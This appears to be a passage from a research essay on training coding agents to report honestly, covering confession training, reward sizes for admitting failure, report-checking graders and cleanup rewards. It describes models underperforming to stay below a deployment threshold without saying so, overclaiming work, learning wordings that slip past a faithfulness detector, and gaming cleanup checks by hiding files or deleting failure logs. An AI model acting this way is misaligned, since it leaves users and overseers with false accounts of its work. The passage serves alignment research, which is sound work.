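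In a follow-up with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on tests unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say it wasn't sure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on one test, in which the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most confessions that counted as failures on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below that limit.

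Models more often fail to confess when they were confused than when they broke a rule on purpose. Confessions will therefore help least with failures the agent hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. But the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so a developer can add confessions to every training task, not just to special honesty tests.

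### How much to pay for an admission

A reward for admitting failure can be too small to work. If a gullible judge gives false claims an average reward of 0.3, admissions must average more than 0.3. If the grader confirms 90% of true admissions, the reward for a confirmed admission would have to be above 0.33.

The reward for an honest answer can also be too large. In the programming task from Bottman and Oblomkov, the honest answer about a buggy program is to call it buggy and give an input that proves it. Bottman and Oblomkov varied the ratio of this answer's average reward at the start of training to the reward for a bluff. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised correct programs about as well after training as before. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. The large reward for finding bugs had also changed how the models judged programs without bugs.

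If admitting failure earns too much reward, an agent might similarly start to report working fixes as failures. Giving the same bonus for every accurate report, as in the repair example, should limit this, because an agent that wrongly reports a failure loses the bonus. But the correction begins only once such errors appear, because reports after a success provide no gradient to maintain accurate reporting as long as they are all the same.

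Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the model is good at producing evidence. In their logic puzzles, one model first trained only on a reward for verified answers stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs after they lowered the ratio. When they used the lower ratio from the start, the same model fell to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered to 47% at most. For a failed repair, the corresponding skill would be naming the failing test or the missing part of the work, which a grader can check.

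Another risk is that the agent stops trying. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model a fixed reward for answering "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. When that reward was too high relative to the expected reward for attempting an answer, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. A repair agent is less exposed to this risk because it can try first and admit failure afterwards. It gets a reward of 0.5 for giving up immediately and an average of 1.0 for trying and then reporting honestly. But on a task it solves only 2% of the time, trying adds just 0.02, so a length penalty of 0.05 for a single extra turn would make giving up the better choice.

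### Graders that read the record

All of these methods rely on a grader that can tell an accurate report from a false one, and for that the grader needs a record of the episode as well as the report. "I reviewed all 300 files" reads the same whether or not it is true, so a grader without the record must score both versions equally. If it rewards reports that sound complete, it will also give a lower score to an agent that admits it read only 200. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for overclaiming. They also point out that if training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report, even a perfect grader has no false reports to penalise.

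FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, is the most thoroughly measured grader for coding reports. It receives the full report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing from afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the transcript, looking for the kinds of error that Yang and colleagues found when they studied real sessions. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

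The baseline was the same model with only an instruction to find any unfaithful claims in the report. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were really unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims it left alone | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

We calculate from the published rates that FaithDetector missed about 63 of roughly 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 of 1,872 faithful ones. Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error in one score and gives the faithful and unfaithful classes equal weight.

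Random errors at these rates would do little harm to training. In the repair example, a false claim would earn the 0.5 bonus 13% of the time and an admission would earn it 98% of the time, so the push towards honesty would fall from 0.12 to 0.10.

But the detector's errors aren't random, and an agent can learn during training which false claims it misses. Suppose the agent finds a wording that the detector misses 90% of the time. A false claim worded this way would earn 0.45 on average, still slightly less than the 0.49 for an admission. If another part of the reward added 0.3 for reports that sound successful, the false claim would earn much more than the admission. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates tool outputs learned to add assurances of success to them. These assurances raised the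 model's scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. A grader should therefore rely on what the tools returned, not on what the agent wrote about it during the episode.

False alarms cause a different problem, because they give the agent a reason to claim less. If one flag is enough to lose the whole bonus and the errors are independent, an agent whose report is entirely true loses the bonus 13% of the time with six claims and 36% of the time with 20. Making fewer claims lowers this risk, so the safest report would contain no checkable claims.

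In one false alarm, an agent ran `npm install` and reported that this created a lock file. The command normally does so, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Using that verdict as a reward would teach the agent either to check for the file, which is harmless, or to leave it out of the report.

Yang and colleagues propose guarding against vague reports by testing graders on three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate one should get the highest score for the report. A good report from the agent that missed one of its seven tooltips would list the places it had updated and mention the one it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error, but it wouldn't tell the user what the agent had done.

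Even a grader that can check reports against a reliable record may distrust honest ones. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether language models could use a verified record to tell if a reporter was lying. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters caught every liar, but it cleared honest reporters in only 62% of cases in one situation and 42% in another. A grader like this would still favour true reports over false ones, but it would deny the bonus to about half of the honest ones, which makes vague reports more attractive.

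Some claims can't be settled from the record, and Yang and colleagues left these out of their test. A trainer can't leave them out, because it has to give every report a reward. Treating them as true rewards claims that nobody can check, while treating them as false gives the agent a reason to collect evidence or to say less.

An agent whose own tests all pass may honestly report that the bug is fixed even though a hidden test fails. If the grader checked the report against the hidden result, it would mark the report as false and push the agent to be more cautious than its evidence warrants. A grader that checked the report only against the agent's record would accept "the tests I ran pass" but reject "the bug is fixed in all cases".

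Yang and colleagues haven't trained an agent with FaithDetector. They measured its accuracy on reports by agents that had never tried to evade it, so we should expect it to be less accurate when used as a reward.

### What laboratories say they reward

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a coding agent for completing the task, for disciplined engineering and for partial progress in failed attempts. It also describes a penalty for repeated text in the agent's reasoning and final response, which applies whether or not the task succeeds. This penalty gives the final response a learning signal, but it doesn't discourage a false report that avoids repetition.

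The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) bases its rewards for software tasks on test results, regression checks, and a judge that examines the patch. Reviewer agents may also inspect the changes along with execution traces and test results. These agents therefore see much of what a grader of the agent's final report would need, though their job is to decide whether to accept the patch.

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) rewards the text more directly, since its agent writes research reports. It scores the finished report on basic properties, overall quality and faithfulness. A research report is mostly about its subject, so faithfulness here presumably means agreement with the sources. A report can agree with every source it cites and still exaggerate how many the agent read. The agent gets a separate reward of 1 if it decides correctly when to stop and 0 if it doesn't.

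OpenAI has said it is expanding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This comes closest to rewarding an admission of failure, although it covers tasks that can't be done rather than ordinary repairs that go wrong.

### Checking what the agent leaves behind

Cleanup is easier to grade than a report because a program can inspect the result. For agents that use simulated services, the Keye-VL report describes rewards based on the state of the environment after the agent finishes. A similar check for the repair could list the files and processes before and after the episode, check the differences against a list of allowed changes, and rerun the tests in case the cleanup broke something.

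The trainer can also branch at the first cleanup turn. Eight continuations from turn 38 take 24 turns, compared with 320 for eight new episodes. Unlike reports, these continuations change the files, so each needs its own copy of the environment.

If the bonus for a clean workspace applies only when the hidden tests pass, failed repairs will never train the agent to clean up. If it applies to every episode, it may discourage useful work. Suppose that writing a debugging script raises the chance of a working fix from 70% to 80%, but the agent forgets to delete the script half the time. If the reward is 1 for a working fix and 0.2 for a clean workspace, the expected loss from forgetting is 0.10, which cancels the expected gain from the script. The agent would have no reason to write the script until it had learned to delete it reliably. Applying the cleanup reward only to the cleanup turns avoids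 this conflict.

The agent can also satisfy the check in the wrong way. It might move its leftovers to a directory that the program doesn't inspect, or delete the log that shows a failed test. A command that removes all untracked files would pass a simple check but also destroy notes that the user hadn't saved to the repository. Training environments could include such notes and penalise the agent for deleting them.

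A reward for cleanup does little for an agent that almost never cleans up. If the agent deletes its script 1% of the time, a bonus of 0.2 gives an expected push on the log-odds of deletion of only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.002$ per episode. Training it to imitate one example of cleanup gives a push of 0.99, about 500 times as large. So it makes sense to start with supervised examples and switch to rewards once the agent sometimes cleans up on its own. The same applies to an agent that almost never admits failure.

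The examples need as much care as the graders. If every example report admits a failure, the agent may learn to admit failure even when it succeeded. If the person who wrote the examples had seen the hidden test results, the agent may learn to state results it has no evidence for. If every cleanup example deletes something, the agent may start deleting files in workspaces that were already clean.
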